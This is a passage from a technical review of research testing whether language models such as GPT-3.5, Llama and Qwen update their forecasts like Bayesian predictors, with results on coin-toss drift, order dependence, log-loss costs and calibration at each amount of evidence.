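The experiments tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, the models' 25-toss continuations mostly stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4's did not for two of the three coins. Their 100-toss continuations drifted more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecast in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

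Falck and colleagues also measured how much the estimate of the coin's bias varied between continuations, which should reflect the remaining uncertainty. GPT-3.5's estimates varied too little after few tosses, and the variation shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew.

A forecaster can pass the drift test and still not be Bayesian. The fading counts that Gupta and colleagues fitted pass it exactly, because when the next toss is drawn from the current forecast, the expected change in the forecast is zero. But forecasts from fading counts depend on the order of the tosses. If each new toss keeps being drawn from the current forecast, the tosses also eventually become all heads or all tails, however much evidence there was at the start.

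### How much do the violations cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such violations rule out exact Bayesian inference. They argue that the useful question is how much log loss the violations cause. On average, a forecast from one ordering of the examples has a log loss at least as high as that of the forecast averaged over orderings, and the difference is the extra loss from using only one ordering.

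They measured the first part for Qwen2.5 models on coins and on sequences of four symbols. The table gives the divergence from the Bayesian forecast in bits, after mixing each forecast with 1% uniform guessing.

| Observations | Coin, 7B | Coin, 14B | Four symbols, 7B | Four symbols, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
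| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The models' predictions also reflected uncertainty about the kind of text in the prompt. After four observations, the models assigned 9–16% of the probability to tokens that were not possible outcomes. The table doesn't show this because the researchers rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

With a single ordering, the 7B model's divergence after 256 coin tosses was 0.020 bits. An exact forecaster's regret at that point is about 0.003 bits, by the formula (V − 1)/(2t), so the model's total regret was roughly 0.023 bits. An exact forecaster would have that much regret after about 32 tosses. The loss per toss is small, so the defence works for someone who cares about average log loss. It works much less well for someone who needs the model to use all its evidence.

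Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order dependence to the position codes. Restarting the codes within each example cut the variation between orderings by a factor of 21 but raised the loss by 0.020 nats. They also found that the 7B model uses the counts it stores. When they transplanted the relevant part of its activations from one coin prompt into another, the difference between the scores for the two outcomes moved 85–88% of the way to its value in the first prompt.

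Another defence is that the drift is temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the context. Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers drawn separately from the model reduced this early drift.

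Less drift did not guarantee better calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, the five starting answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, matching its accuracy when asked directly, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20. Repeated answers to one question differ from new coin tosses, so this result doesn't show that the longer drifts Falck and colleagues found would disappear.

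### Evidence in ordinary language

Researchers have no exact posterior for most natural text, but they can check whether changes in belief are predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's belief before reasoning predicts which way reasoning will move it, which a Bayesian's belief should not do. The test is stricter when the evidence comes from the world, because a wrong prior also makes changes predictable. A model that starts with a 70% estimate of heads will on average lower it after seeing tosses of a fair coin, even if it updates perfectly.

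Studies from 2026 find errors in both directions:

- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose experiments and compared how their beliefs changed with the changes expected of a rational agent. All the models overreacted to new results. The beliefs came partly from another language model's reading of their reasoning.
- *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) presented evidence in mock trials. The models' updating was close to Bayesian overall, but weak evidence after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability of conviction. Order should not matter for independent evidence, and the effect persisted when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating.
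- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found roughly Bayesian updating early in games and worse updating in long ones, where the changes in belief also became smaller.

### Measuring calibration at each amount of evidence

The usual calibration score groups answers by the model's stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. This score can be perfect even when the model doesn't adjust its confidence to the evidence. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 200 answers, 100 of them given after two examples and 100 after fifty. If 70 of the first hundred and 90 of the second are correct, overall accuracy is 80% and the score is perfect, but the model was overconfident by 10 points after two examples and underconfident by 10 points after fifty.

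*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) defines a separate calibration error for each turn of a conversation and one for all turns together. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) does the same for each level of information in guessing games and similar tasks. In its tests, the errors were typically 40 to 80 points out of 100, both for the confidence that models stated in words and for the probability they gave to their answer being true.

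With coins, how the error changes with the number of tosses, t, also helps identify its cause. If only the prior is wrong, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. If the model gradually discounts old tosses, each new toss keeps moving the forecast the same fraction of the way toward the latest outcome, even after hundreds of tosses. If the model exaggerates the majority outcome, the forecast settles at a value more extreme than the coin's bias.
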